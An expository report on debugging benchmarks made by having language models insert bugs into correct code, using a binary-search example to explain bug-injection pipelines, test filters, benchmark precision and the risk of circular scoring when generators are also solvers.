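# Debugging benchmarks made by having a strong language model insert bugs into correct code, and the risk of circular results

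## What these benchmarks are and why builders use them

A debugging benchmark is a fixed set of faulty programs that researchers use to measure how well a language model repairs code. The model receives each program, usually with a description of what the code should do, and returns a new version. The researchers then run tests on that version and count the repair as a success if every test passes.

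Researchers used to collect buggy programs written by people, taking them from software project histories or programming contests. Many now make them by asking a strong language model to insert bugs into working code, and use the results to test other models. *DebugBench* (Tian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) pioneered this method with 4,253 items in C++, Java and Python, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to insert the bugs.

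### The task and the roles in it

Binary search makes a convenient example. It finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the stretch of the list where the value could still lie. In Python it takes a few lines:

```python
def find(values, target):
    low, high = 0, len(values)
    while low < high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        if values[middle] == target:
            return middle
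        if values[middle] < target:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle
    return -1
```

Here `low` is the first position left to search, and `high` is the position just after the last one. When they are equal, nothing is left to search, and the function returns -1 for "not found". Changing `low < high` to `low <= high` makes the loop keep running at that point. On the list 2, 5, 8, a search for 5 still works, but a search for 9 moves `low` past the end of the list and the program crashes. A search for 6 leaves `low` and `high` both at position 2, and the loop never ends.

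Real benchmarks contain faults of this size. *QuixBugs* (Lin, Koppel and colleagues) has 40 short programs with one faulty line each. One of them is nearly the same as the example. Its code, as printed in *PathFix* (2025), has `lo <= hi` where `lo < hi` is correct.

The correct version above is the *reference program*. The *generator* is the model that makes the buggy version from it, and the change it makes on purpose is an *injected bug*. The *solver* is the model under test, which gets the version with `<=` and has to return a working search. The same model can be both generator and solver, in separate sessions.

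The *test oracle* is the set of tests whose result decides whether a program counts as correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) puts the whole task into symbols. A debugging system M takes a buggy program C and a task description x, and returns a revised program M(C, x). A function F has the value 1 if a program passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Benchmarks and Solutions in Software Engineering*, define program repair a little more broadly, with room for other kinds of specification and for limits on time or code quality, but benchmark builders mostly stay with tests. The *pass rate* over n buggy programs is then the average of F:

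pass rate = (F(M(C₁, x₁)) + F(M(C₂, x₂)) + … + F(M(Cₙ, xₙ))) / n

A solver that repairs 750 of 1,000 programs has a pass rate of 75%. There is normally no partial credit, so a solver that fixes three of the four bugs in a program scores zero for it. Most builders allow one attempt per program and call the result pass@1.

These benchmarks depend on tests to tell correct fixes from wrong ones. Suppose the tests for binary search only look up values that are in the list. The version with `<=` passes them all, because the fault shows only when the value is missing. In *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark*, Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) ran five repair tools of the time on the Java half of QuixBugs and got 64 patches that passed every test. Extra tests and manual inspection showed that 33 of them were wrong. Those tools searched for any change that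 would satisfy the tests, and there were only six or seven tests per program, so the figure is close to a worst case. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates a false-positive rate of 1.85% for its newer collection.

The reference program is correct in the same limited sense: it passes its tests. Binary search is itself the standard cautionary tale. In Java, the sum of `low` and `high` can exceed the largest number that an ordinary integer holds, and it then turns negative. According to Google Research's *Extra, Extra*, this happens only on arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, a size that the authors of early textbooks did not contemplate. The fault sat in Java's standard library for about nine years before anyone reported it in 2006, as *Binary Search Variants* (2026) recounts. (Python's integers grow as needed, so the version above is safe.)

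### Why inject bugs at all

Builders inject bugs mostly because suitable buggy programs are scarce. A benchmark item needs a buggy program, a correct counterpart and tests that tell them apart. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* that public datasets offer plenty of correct programs with tests but hardly any buggy versions of them. Injection supplies those versions. Every item then has a known correct answer, and comparing the two versions shows exactly which lines the generator changed, so a builder can score a solver's edits as well as its test results.

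Defects4J, for years the default benchmark for repairing Java code, began with 357 bugs from five projects. Tian and colleagues count between 40 and 151 examples in earlier studies of debugging by language models. By contrast, Szalontai and colleagues turned 3,438 correct programs into 12,629 buggy ones, and Tian and colleagues put the cost of having GPT-4 write their bugs at about $124. Larger benchmarks measure pass rates more precisely. With 40 items and a pass rate near one half, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two solvers could easily be due to chance. With 4,000 items, the standard error is under one point. This slightly overstates the gain in precision, since several buggy versions of one reference program are not independent of each other.

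A builder who injects bugs can also choose what kind to inject. Lin and colleagues sorted the 40 QuixBugs faults into 14 classes, of which the largest has six members and four have just one, too few to measure a pass rate. Tian and colleagues specified the bug type in the generator's prompt and got at least 45 items for each of 18 types. They found that GPT-4 repaired 94% of missing colons but only 63% of bugs involving a misused variable, a difference that can't be seen in an overall score.

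Injecting new bugs also reduces contamination, the risk that the test items were in a solver's training data. If a bug and its fix have been on the web for years, a model may recall the fix instead of working it out. Tian and colleagues note that ChatGPT could list every project in Defects4J. A newly injected bug has not been on the web, but the correct program, which is the answer, may have been. Tian and colleagues addressed this by taking their reference programs from solutions posted after June 2022 on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. GPT-4's official training data ended in September 2021. Szalontai and colleagues drew on older public collections, including QuixBugs itself, so a solver may well have memorized some of their reference programs. Any published benchmark can also end up in the training data of later models.

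A *naturally occurring bug* is a fault that a person made in ordinary programming. A collection of such bugs is itself evidence that people make them, and injected bugs lack that evidence. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) describes the items in Defects4J as bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, draws its tasks from issues that users and developers raised on GitHub, the code-hosting site. QuixBugs is usually grouped with these benchmarks but fits less well, because people wrote its challenges on purpose. Its programs come from a contest that the startup Quixey ran from 2011 to 2013, in which programmers had one minute to fix a faulty line and win $100. Program repair researchers used to insist on real bugs, at least in principle. Ye and colleagues repeat a requirement that a usable benchmark contain real bugs, not seeded ones, but they then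 use QuixBugs.

### Seeded faults before language models

The idea of planting faults in code is half a century older than the language models that now do it. Around 1970, Gerald Weinberg proposed adding known errors to a program and recording how fast a programmer found them, partly as a measurement and partly to keep programmers alert. This resembles a debugging benchmark, but the research that followed used planted faults to evaluate tests instead.

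One use of planted faults, called fault seeding, was to estimate how many natural faults a program contained. Suppose a team plants 20 faults in its program, and its tests find 10 of them along with 4 that nobody planted. If the tests catch both kinds equally well, the program had about 8 natural faults, and about 4 remain. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares seeded faults to fish that biologists tag to estimate a population, and warns that tagged chub can be used to estimate the number of trout only if the two are equally easy to catch.

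Mutation testing made the planting of bugs systematic. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace it to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971 and to publications later in that decade. A tool applies fixed rules to a correct program, such as "replace one comparison with another", and produces many copies, called mutants, with one small change each. One such change, turning `<` into `<=`, is also among the textbook chapter's examples of a typical seeded fault. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original program. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number that could be killed, which excludes mutants that behave the same as the original.

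Researchers who use such tiny changes in place of real mistakes make two assumptions. The first is that competent programmers write code that is nearly right, so their faults are small. The second is that tests that catch small faults will also catch most large ones. Andrews, Briand and colleagues note that mutation produces large numbers of faults in a systematic and repeatable way, but leaves open whether conclusions drawn from those faults hold for real ones. The same advantage and uncertainty apply to debugging benchmarks built from inserted bugs.

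In mutation testing, a mutant that passes every test is useful because it may reveal a gap in the test suite. Benchmark builders instead discard such mutants with an automatic check, or *validation filter*, because the tests could not show whether a repair worked. For example, if the tests for binary search never look up a missing value, the filter discards the `<=` version as harmless, so the benchmark contains no faults that its tests cannot detect.

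### Setting a problem without being able to solve it

A model can write a debugging problem that it cannot solve because it has more information when inserting the bug than when fixing it. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct code and a bug type, and instructed it to return a version with a bug of that type. Many different changes would meet that instruction, and running the tests afterwards shows whether the chosen change broke the code. The solver starts from the buggy program, and the solver prompt they print has no place for the correct one. The solver has to find the faulty line and then find a change that makes every test pass. When GPT-4 is the solver, it also has no memory of inserting the bug in another session.

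Binary search shows how much harder it can be to find a bug than to insert one. In a version where `high` starts one past the last element, the generator only has to change the loop condition from `low < high` to `low <= high`. The new line looks normal to the solver because it is correct in another common version, where `high` starts at the last element. It is wrong here only because it doesn't match the starting value of `high` and the way the loop updates it.

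GPT-4's results on DebugBench support this. Tian and colleagues report that it repaired 75.0% of the items, so it failed on about a quarter of a benchmark built from its own bugs. This figure calls for some caution because over half of the items combine two to four bugs using a merging rule, and GPT-4 never wrote those combinations. But GPT-4 still failed on about a fifth of the single-bug items, based on the published rates weighted by the number of items of each type. It failed on three in ten single logic bugs, the type closest to the binary search example. Broken items can't explain most of these failures, because three programmers using ordinary debugging tools repaired 193 of the 216 bugs they attempted.

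A "strong" generator is a model that codes well compared with the other models of its day, so the description dates quickly. GPT-4 led the six models that Tian and colleagues tested. Two years later, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* used GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for its largest programs, Claude Opus 4.7 as generators, and it already includes results for the newer GPT-5.5. The bugs in a benchmark stay the same while solvers improve, so a generator that was better than other models when it wrote the bugs may be an average solver a year later. A generator also doesn't have to be a leading model, because inserting bugs and fixing them are to some extent separate skills. Szalontai and colleagues used WizardCoder, an open model with 13 billion parameters, which they had trained on pairs of accepted and rejected human solutions. The 13 solvers they tested did worse on its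 bugs than on the older benchmarks.

The remaining concern, called *circularity* in this report, is that a benchmark's scores, or the checks on its quality, may depend on the same models that built it or on closely related models. GPT-4 wrote the bugs in DebugBench and then came first among the solvers. Three of the nine solvers on the main part of *Precise Debugging Benchmark* had also served as its generators. GPT-4's first place may reflect only skill, since it was probably the best programmer among the six models. But a model might also find it easier to spot the kinds of mistakes it tends to generate, which would inflate its score, or it might miss the faults that seemed natural to it as a generator, which would lower its score. A pass rate alone cannot separate either effect from debugging skill.

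## How a model is prompted to break a correct program

Benchmark builders differ mainly in how much they decide before the model inserts a bug. They can specify the type of bug, the kind of edit and even which line to change. Anything they leave open depends on the model's tendencies, which a closely related model being tested may share.

### Naming the bug type

DebugBench has the simplest design. Tian and colleagues collected 3,206 solutions that LeetCode users had submitted, along with the problem statements and some example inputs. Before inserting bugs, they checked that each solution passed LeetCode's whole test suite for its problem and included the necessary details, such as a release date. About 72% of the submitted code met these conditions.

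Tian and colleagues chose the type of bug in advance, such as "undefined methods", and let GPT-4 choose the line and the edit. GPT-4 had to add a bug that caused unexpected behavior, write out the whole program again without comments about the bug, and explain the bug in 15 words. The prompt did not include the problem statement, so GPT-4 had to infer the program's purpose from the code.

Each request produced one bug. Tian and colleagues combined these bugs using a rule similar to the way version-control software merges several programmers' changes. They therefore budgeted for only 2,760 injection requests, well under the number of items in the finished benchmark.

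To pass the validation filter, a new version had to fail at least one test, contain no comment that could reveal the bug, and come with a thorough explanation that matched the assigned bug type. Of 3,000 generated versions, 79.2% passed. Judging an explanation isn't mechanical like running tests, and a version can have a sensible explanation but the wrong kind of bug.

Three programmers therefore inspected 180 cases by hand and found a valid bug of the right type in 97.4% of them. In 93.2%, the bug resembled one from real debugging and had no obvious clues. None contained private data, and 92.1% met all the criteria. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so between 4% and 12% of the benchmark probably fails at least one criterion.

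Tian and colleagues print several flawed cases that got past the filter. When asked for an undefined method, GPT-4 once wrote an infinite loop, which also fails the tests. When asked for an undefined object, it used one called `undefined`, a name programmers are unlikely to choose by accident. Another item, printed as an ordinary example, calls a missing method named `doSomething`. GPT-3.5 added an empty method with that name, and the program passed.

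### Choosing the edit at random

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* leaves fewer decisions to the generator. Its software first applies simple rules to find the lines that it can safely change. These rules exclude function headers, for example, and they prevent deletions that would break the indentation Python relies on. The software then makes three random choices:

- an operation, which is to insert, delete or replace a line;
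- one of five broad bug categories;
- a subset of the lines where that operation is possible.

A model from a pool of generators receives these choices together with the reference program and the task description. It has to change exactly one of the listed lines, without adding a comment, and leave everything else as it was. The prompt requires a hard bug, not an easy one such as a typo or a variable used before its declaration. The software repeats this 20 times for each reference program and keeps the versions that fail the tests.

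The pipeline chooses the operation and the lines at random but uses a language model to write the bug, partly because rule-based edits were too easy to repair. In an early pilot, frontier models repaired at least 90% of the programs broken by rule-based edits like those used in mutation testing, which left little room to compare solvers. A language model can also use the task description to make a mistake that suits the task.

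The binary search from the previous section shows how the test check works. Suppose the random draw selects a replacement in the category of faulty checks, on one of the two lines that contain a `<`. Suppose the tests search the list `[2, 5, 8]` for the values 5, 6, 8 and 9, with a time limit on each test. If the generator makes the familiar change from `low < high` to `low <= high`, the searches for 6 and 9 fail and the program enters the benchmark.

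The generator could instead change `values[middle] < target` to `values[middle] <= target`. This looks like the same off-by-one mistake, but it has no effect because the function has already returned if the two values are equal. The program still passes every possible test, so the filter rightly rejects it.

In another draw, the generator might introduce a real bug by changing `high = middle` to `high = middle - 1`. Because `high` marks the position just after the last candidate, the search now skips an element and never finds the 2 in the list 2, 5, 8. But none of the four tests searches for 2, so they all pass. The filter therefore rejects this version too, and the builder can't tell it from the harmless one.

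The released software includes an optional check on the tests. It runs them on the reference program before any injection and excludes lines that no test executes, because no test could reveal a bug there. The check would not help in this example, because the search for 6 executes the line `high = middle` but gives the right answer with or without the bug. Only another test, such as a search for 2, would catch it. The software can also prompt a language model to write more tests, and it keeps those that the reference program passes.

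### Blocks of lines and combinations of bugs

Real bugs often span several lines, so the builders made a second set in which the generator rewrites a block of neighboring lines. But a generator prompted to change four lines may put the fault in one and make harmless changes to the others. A solver could then repair the program by restoring that one line, and any score based on the number of necessary edits would be wrong.

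The builders therefore added an *atomicity filter*. It restores some but not all of the changed lines, runs the tests, and repeats this for every such selection. The bug stays in the benchmark only if every partial repair still fails the tests. A block of B changed lines has 2^B − 2 partial repairs, which is 2 for a block of two lines and 14 for a block of four.

The benchmark uses blocks only in programs of more than 35 lines, but binary search is long enough to show the logic. Suppose the generator changes two neighboring lines, so that they read:

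```python
        if values[middle] <= target:
            low = middle
```

The searches for 6 and 9 now never end, so the program fails its tests. But restoring only the second line, `low = middle + 1`, makes all the tests pass, because the `<=` was harmless. The filter rejects this block. A different pair of changes survives:

```python
    low, high = 0, len(values) - 1
    while low <= high:
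```

With both changes, the search for 6 never ends. Restoring only the first line brings back the familiar `<=` bug, and restoring only the second makes the search miss the 8. Both partial repairs fail, so the block counts as one bug.

Even so, changing the single line `high = middle` to `high = middle - 1` repairs this program by turning it into the other common version of binary search. The filter can't find this repair because it only tries changing parts of the program back to the reference. Based on the percentages that *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives for a hand-checked sample, about 3% of passing repairs lost credit because the bug had more than one minimal fix.

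To make harder items, the software also combines bugs that have passed the test check. It puts up to four single-line bugs, or up to three blocks, in one reference program. Single-line bugs must be at least three lines apart, and blocks at least five. The builders want the bugs to be independent, so that fixing one doesn't change how much work it takes to fix another.

Bugs can interact even when they are several lines apart. Suppose the tests for binary search also include a search for 2, so that `high = middle - 1` counts as a bug, and the software combines it with `low <= high`, seven lines further up. On its own, the first bug makes the search for 2 fail, and the second makes the searches for 6 and 9 fail. With both bugs present, the searches for 2 and 6 work and only the search for 9 crashes. A solver can then fix the program by starting `high` at `len(values) - 1`, on a line the generator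 didn't change. In the hand-checked sample, interactions between bugs affected about 1.65% of passing repairs.

For the single-line set, the builders tried up to 100 combinations per reference program and kept at most five programs for each number of bugs, which gave 7,589 items. They then ran nine models on these items and removed the 1,838 that at least seven models repaired perfectly, without unnecessary edits, leaving 5,751. This filter makes the benchmark harder, but its contents then depend on which bugs those nine models could repair. The set with multi-line blocks has only 484 items, 256 from programming exercises and the rest from larger software projects.

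### Breaking functions in whole projects

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) injected bugs into 128 popular Python repositories (a repository is the collection of source files and tests that makes up a software project). They made the bugs in several ways, mainly to train models. In the method they call LM Modify, software lists the functions outside the test folders and sends them to a generator, usually OpenAI's o3-mini. They prompt the generator to write a new version of the function with a logical bug that will break existing tests.

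The builders chose the function and left the type of bug to the model. The prompt offers three suggestions, drawn at random from a list of nine, such as mishandling an empty input or silently ignoring an error. It also asks for a subtle bug and rules out syntax errors and comments that mark the bug's location. Yang and colleagues found the ban on comments necessary because models otherwise tended to point out their own bugs. The suggestions were less effective at making the bugs varied, and in spot checks most were simple mistakes in assigning variables.

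A candidate passes the filter if at least one test that used to succeed now fails. Of 31,950 candidates, 17,887 (56%) passed, and each candidate cost about 0.38 cents to generate. The yield tended to be lower in repositories whose tests covered less of the code. For Flask, a framework for building websites, generating 402 candidates took 23 minutes and cost $2.47, and 267 of them passed the filter. Together they broke 422 of Flask's 474 tests. The 11 Flask tasks in SWE-bench, which come from the project's real history, broke only 15 of 207. According to Yang and colleagues, the difference arises because maintainers rarely accept a change that breaks existing tests, so most tests have no recorded bug.

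The filter also discards any candidate that makes the test run take longer than two minutes. It would discard the binary search with `low <= high`, because the search for 6 never ends. Unless a project sets its own time limits for individual tests, the filter will remove most infinite loops, even though they are valid bugs.

A function in a repository has no problem statement, so the solver needs some other description of what is wrong. Yang and colleagues asked a model to write one in the style of a GitHub issue. The model received the injected change, the code of a failing test, the test output and a real issue to imitate, and had to describe how to reproduce the problem without explaining the cause. The issue text cost about 2.5 cents to generate, more than six times as much as the bug.

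A model also writes the issue text, and a detailed description can make a bug far easier to find. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the descriptions were too vague or gave away the solution. They also left the failing tests in the repository, where a solver can read and run them. For these reasons, they consider the items unsuitable for evaluation as they stand. They suggest deleting the failing tests and checking the issue texts, and say that using synthetic bugs for evaluation would also require a thorough comparison with real ones.

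Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, used LM Modify as a baseline in evaluating their own method. They allowed each generator up to five attempts per file and stopped at the first version that broke a passing test. They then checked manually for trivial edits, such as replacing a function's code with `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. A test filter alone would accept such an edit, because a function that does nothing can break many tests.

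*Precise Debugging Benchmark* took its remaining 228 items from repositories that Yang and colleagues had prepared. The builders sampled ten repositories and let the generator rewrite blocks of up to 30 lines, but only 32 files from six of them yielded usable bugs. A 30-line change has over a billion partial repairs, too many for the full atomicity filter to test, so the builders tested only those that restore a single line. A bug can therefore pass the filter even if restoring two of its changed lines would repair the program.

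### Choosing the location by attention

A builder can also choose where to insert a bug by measuring how a model processes the code. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called BugFarm. The tool uses a language model's attention weights, which describe how much each token (a word or symbol in the code) contributes to the model's representation of the other tokens. Changing a part with little weight should barely alter the model's representation of the program, so the model should have difficulty distinguishing the buggy version from the correct one.

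BugFarm works in five steps:

1. It runs a Java method through the model and averages the attention weights to get one number per token.
2. It marks the 10% of tokens with the lowest numbers, then uses the share of marked tokens in each statement to find the 10% of statements that receive the least attention.
3. It asks GPT-3.5-turbo for up to three buggy versions, with changes only in those statements.
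4. It discards versions that are not valid code, measures attention again and discards any version in which a changed statement is no longer among the least attended.
5. It runs the project's tests and keeps the versions that fail.

About 86% of BugFarm's valid versions failed a test, a much higher share than for LM Modify, although the two were used on different projects and programming languages. BugFarm's bugs were also hard to repair automatically. The repair tool FitRepair fixed 28% of them, compared with 36% and 49% of the bugs from two other injection tools.

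It is not clear how much of this difficulty comes from the location. BugFarm's bugs involved 3.2 statements on average, against 2.7 and 2.0 for the other tools, and longer bugs are usually harder to fix. FitRepair also ran on a larger version of CodeT5, one of the three models whose attention weights determined the locations. Bugs in the same places might not be difficult for a solver from another model family. The method also needs access to a model's internal weights, so a builder can't use it to target closed models such as GPT-4 directly.

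### What the tests miss

All these pipelines rely on tests to decide what counts as a bug. Ibrahimzada and colleagues measured how many real bugs such a filter discards. Across BugFarm and the two other tools, 265,360 altered programs were valid code and still passed every test. Three people judged each program in a balanced sample of 300, and by majority vote 143 were real bugs. Some of the 97 judges were beginners, so the exact share is uncertain, but if it is anywhere near half, the filter discards many usable bugs. The discarded bugs appear only in situations the tests don't cover, so the bugs that remain tend to have more obvious effects.

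Weak tests can also let a faulty repair pass. The filter guarantees that the tests detect the injected bug, but they may miss new mistakes that the solver introduces. In the binary search example, a solver might correctly change `low <= high` back to `low < high` but also change `high = middle` to `high = middle - 1`. All four original tests would pass, and the solver would get full credit for a program that can't find the 2.

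*Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimated how often this happens. Its builders took 216 contest-problem repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests but differed from the reference program, and submitted them to LeetCode, which has a larger set of hidden tests. LeetCode rejected four, which gives the 1.85% estimate in the previous section. With so few rejections, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.7% and 4.7%. The estimate covers only contest problems, whose tests are unusually thorough because contest organizers design them to eliminate wrong solutions. In the same study, experienced programmers read 100 passing repairs and found no errors.

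For comparison, the builders cite a rate of 6.5% for models solving the same kind of problem from scratch. They suspect that repairs do better because a solver starts from a nearly correct program and has fewer chances to add a mistake. The four rejected repairs fit this explanation, since they contained more unnecessary edits than the accepted ones.

Tests can also miss faults in the reference program. In the benchmark's hand-checked sample, some solvers fixed every injected bug but also changed other lines. In 1.9% of these cases, the extra change fixed a real fault that was there before the injection.

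Sometimes the tests reject a repair that is correct. Tian and colleagues first reported that three open models had repaired none of the bugs in DebugBench. Majdoub and Ben Charrada (2024), in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models*, ran five open models on the same benchmark and got pass rates from 44% to 67%. Most of these five models surrounded the code with explanations, which LeetCode can't run, so Majdoub and Ben Charrada used a script to extract the code first. They believe the earlier study got zeros because it skipped this step. The two studies used mostly different models, so this is not certain, but a working code model seems very unlikely to fail on every program when some lacked only a colon.

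## Bugs that models make by accident or learn from real fixes

The prompts in the previous section all asked for a bug, so the results depend on the kinds of bug a model tends to produce on request. Programmers rarely break code on purpose, so some benchmark builders give the model ordinary programming work and collect its *unintended bugs*, the faults it produces while trying to write correct code. Others train a model on mistakes that people made and later fixed, then use it to put similar mistakes into new programs.

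### Writing a function again

The smallest change to the earlier pipelines is to remove a function's body and have a model write a new one, which Yang and colleagues call LM Rewrite. Their software keeps the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs, and its docstring, a short description that Python programmers often put below that line. The generator, usually o3-mini, receives these along with the rest of the file. The prompt is worded like a normal request for a missing function and doesn't mention bugs. The filter is the same as for LM Modify.

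Only 35% of the rewritten functions broke a test, compared with 56% for LM Modify. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model not being asked for a bug, so many of its rewrites work. Others may contain faults that the project's tests don't cover. Each attempt cost 3.93 cents, about ten times as much as with LM Modify. Including failed attempts, a usable bug cost about 11 cents, compared with 0.7 cents for LM Modify. The method produced 4,173 items.

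For that price, a builder gets bugs that arise more naturally, and human judges in the study by Chen and colleagues preferred them to LM Modify's. But the builder no longer knows exactly where the bug is. The median LM Rewrite item changes 24 lines, against 3 for LM Modify, and most of the LM Rewrite changes may be harmless. Chen and colleagues left LM Rewrite out of their comparison of bug sizes because much of the new code just reproduces the old behavior in a different way.

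A failing test also doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake. Suppose the binary search's docstring specifies "a position of the target, or -1". For the list 5, 5 and the target 5, the original returns position 1. A model might write the other common version, where `high` starts at the last element, which is equally correct but returns position 0. If a test requires 1, the filter accepts the new version as a bug, and the solver has to restore a detail that the docstring never specified.

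### Adding a feature

Many real bugs appear when a programmer adds something new and breaks something old. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, imitate this with a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop and can read files, edit them and run commands. They used the agent program SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, in the 128 repositories that Yang and colleagues had prepared. Their method, FeatAdd, has four steps:

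1. The agent explores the repository and picks a feature to add.
2. It writes the feature. The prompt requires related changes in at least two files and forbids breaking existing functionality.
3. When the agent submits its work, software runs the project's old tests and keeps the result if any of them fail.
4. A language model writes a bug report based on the output of the failed tests.

How accidental these bugs are depends on what happened after a run in which every test passed. The main text describes running the model repeatedly in each repository and checking the tests after each run. The caption of the pipeline diagram adds that if the tests passed, the model had to keep changing the code until they failed. If so, some of the bugs were introduced after the model had already added its feature successfully.

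FeatAdd's changes are much larger than those in other collections. Sonwane and colleagues compared 785 of them with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human engineers checked. The average FeatAdd change spans 4.2 files and 4,376 tokens, compared with 1.2 files and 394 tokens in SWE-bench Verified. The difference seems to come from the feature task rather than the agent, since the same agent's changes averaged 1.3 files and 435 tokens when it was told to insert a subtle bug.

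These numbers measure the whole feature, whereas the SWE-bench figures measure the fix. About half of the FeatAdd files are new, and slightly more than half of the lines are documentation (233 on average, compared with 206.5 lines of code). The bug could be in a single line among hundreds, and its fix could be as short as any in SWE-bench. The large changes do give a solver more new code to search.

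A solver can also pass the tests by deleting the feature, which restores the old program. The tests all existed before the feature, so none of them checks that it works.

In some cases, a solver can pass only by deleting at least part of the new work. Sonwane and colleagues give an example from Faker, a library that generates fake names, addresses and other data. The agent apparently added a data category called "technology", and an old test fails because the list of categories is now one entry longer than the fixed list it is compared with. Another example comes from Pygments, a library that colors code for display. A test there fails with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" and an instruction to run a script that updates the stored values. In both projects, a programmer would update the test or the stored values. A solver that has to pass the original test must instead undo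 an improvement that the bug report describes as a fault.

FeatAdd also uses by far the most tokens of these methods. Chen and colleagues ran several methods on the files and repository versions behind the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with up to five attempts for each. FeatAdd used 2.29 million tokens per item, LM Rewrite used 35,000 to 63,000, depending on the model, and LM Modify used 4,000 to 10,000.

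The yield was also substantially lower than that of the other methods, which Chen and colleagues attribute to how little control an open-ended feature request gives over whether anything breaks. All of their published solve rates for FeatAdd correspond to whole numbers of repairs out of 29, which suggests that the set contained 29 items. If so, only about 6% of the starting points produced a usable bug.

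### Keeping wrong solutions

A builder can also collect bugs without an existing program, by giving a model programming problems and keeping its wrong answers. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. It used 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench, which involve practical work such as data analysis and web development, and 279 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. On its first try, Qwen2.5-Max solved 45% of the BigCodeBench problems and 36% of the LiveCodeBench problems.

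Wang and colleagues then removed solutions with trivial syntax errors. They also removed solutions that failed only a benchmark's private tests, because a programmer fixing the code would not have access to those tests. This left 607 buggy programs from BigCodeBench and 151 from LiveCodeBench, covering slightly more than half of the problems in each group. Each attempt needed only one answer from the model, with no separate step for inserting a bug.

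Each of these buggy programs comes with a task description and tests, but no corrected version that differs from it in a few lines. A builder therefore can't say which lines are wrong or how many bugs there are. The program's whole approach may be mistaken, in which case a solver might do better to start over. Judging a repair also depends more on the tests, because there is no correct program to compare it with. Wang and colleagues checked 43 passing repairs by hand and found all of them correct, but with a sample of that size, the true share of wrong repairs could still be as high as about 7%.

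Wang and colleagues were studying self-repair, so they also used Qwen2.5-Max as their main solver. That suits their question, but the set would be a poor basis for ranking models because it contains only problems that Qwen2.5-Max had already failed once. Another solver might have found many of them easy.

Failures become scarce when the tasks are easy for the generator. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, encountered this problem with Django, a framework for building websites. They wanted one buggy version of each of 359 methods (functions that belong to a class). They had already excluded any method whose body could be replaced with a line that returns nothing without breaking a test.

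Shibaev and colleagues first ran Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, three times, which gave them failures for only 89 methods. They then tried the smaller Qwen3-8B on the methods that Qwen3-32B got right, which added 83 failures. Qwen3-0.6B added another 126. All three models had solved the remaining 61 methods, so they made those bugs mechanically by shuffling tokens within each method.

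This cascade gives every method a bug, but the bugs come from different sources. Only a quarter are mistakes by the largest model, and one in six isn't a programming mistake. The source also depends on how easy the method was to write. A solver's overall pass rate combines these groups, and it could change if a builder repeated the procedure with newer models. The median method is only four lines long, which helps explain why Qwen3-32B failed on so few. Longer tasks would give more failures, at least for a while.

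Sonwane and colleagues warn that FeatAdd may run into the same problem, becoming less effective over time if strong models stop breaking things when they add features. The 6% yield estimated above would fit this concern, since Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model than Claude Sonnet 4. But it can't show a decline without a comparable figure for Claude Sonnet 4.

They suggest letting the weaker model they are training produce the bugs. This could work well for training, where the aim is to give a model problems at its own level. In a benchmark, it would mean either testing a model on its own mistakes or choosing a weaker generator whose mistakes may be too easy for the models being tested.

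### Training a model on human mistakes

Real fixes can supply bugs regardless of how often models fail. The direct way to use them is to undo them. Yang and colleagues did this for changes of all kinds, not only bug fixes, in a method they call PR Mirror. They gave a language model the record of a past change and had it undo that change in the current version of the affected files. They did not go back to an old version of each project because their installation instructions might not have worked for it.

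About 34% of these attempts broke a test, which gave 2,344 items. PR Mirror was the most expensive method that Yang and colleagues tried, at 5.53 cents per attempt, because the model had to rewrite entire files. The method also needs a past change for every item, so a project with a short history yields few bugs.

A trained generator can apply what it learned from one project to another. Szalontai and colleagues used one to build their benchmark, MegaBugFix. They drew on Project CodeNet, a collection of almost 14 million solutions that people submitted to 4,053 programming problems. They paired accepted solutions with ones that the same person had submitted to the same problem but that gave wrong answers. If the two programs were at least 70% similar, they treated the rejected one as a buggy version of the accepted one.

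They trained WizardCoder, the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, to write only the difference between the two programs. Programmers call such a record a *diff*. It marks deleted lines with a minus sign and inserted lines with a plus sign, so the familiar bug in binary search looks like this:

```diff
-    while low < high:
+    while low <= high:
```

Szalontai and colleagues chose the diff format after other approaches had failed. Untrained models, mostly small ones, often inserted bugs that were too simple. Models trained to write out the whole buggy program often returned the original unchanged. A model can easily learn to copy the input when nearly every line of the answer should match it. In a diff, the change itself is the main part of the answer.

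They then filtered the training pairs, mostly to remove changes that were too large or had no effect:

- They put both programs into a standard layout first, so that the diff would not contain mere differences in spacing.
- Each diff had to contain both deleted and inserted lines.
- The deleted and inserted lines together could be at most a quarter of the combined length of the two programs.
- The deleted and inserted text had to be between 60% and 80% similar, after sorting the characters of each. Sorting makes `a + b` and `b + a` identical, so the filter removes changes that only swap the order.

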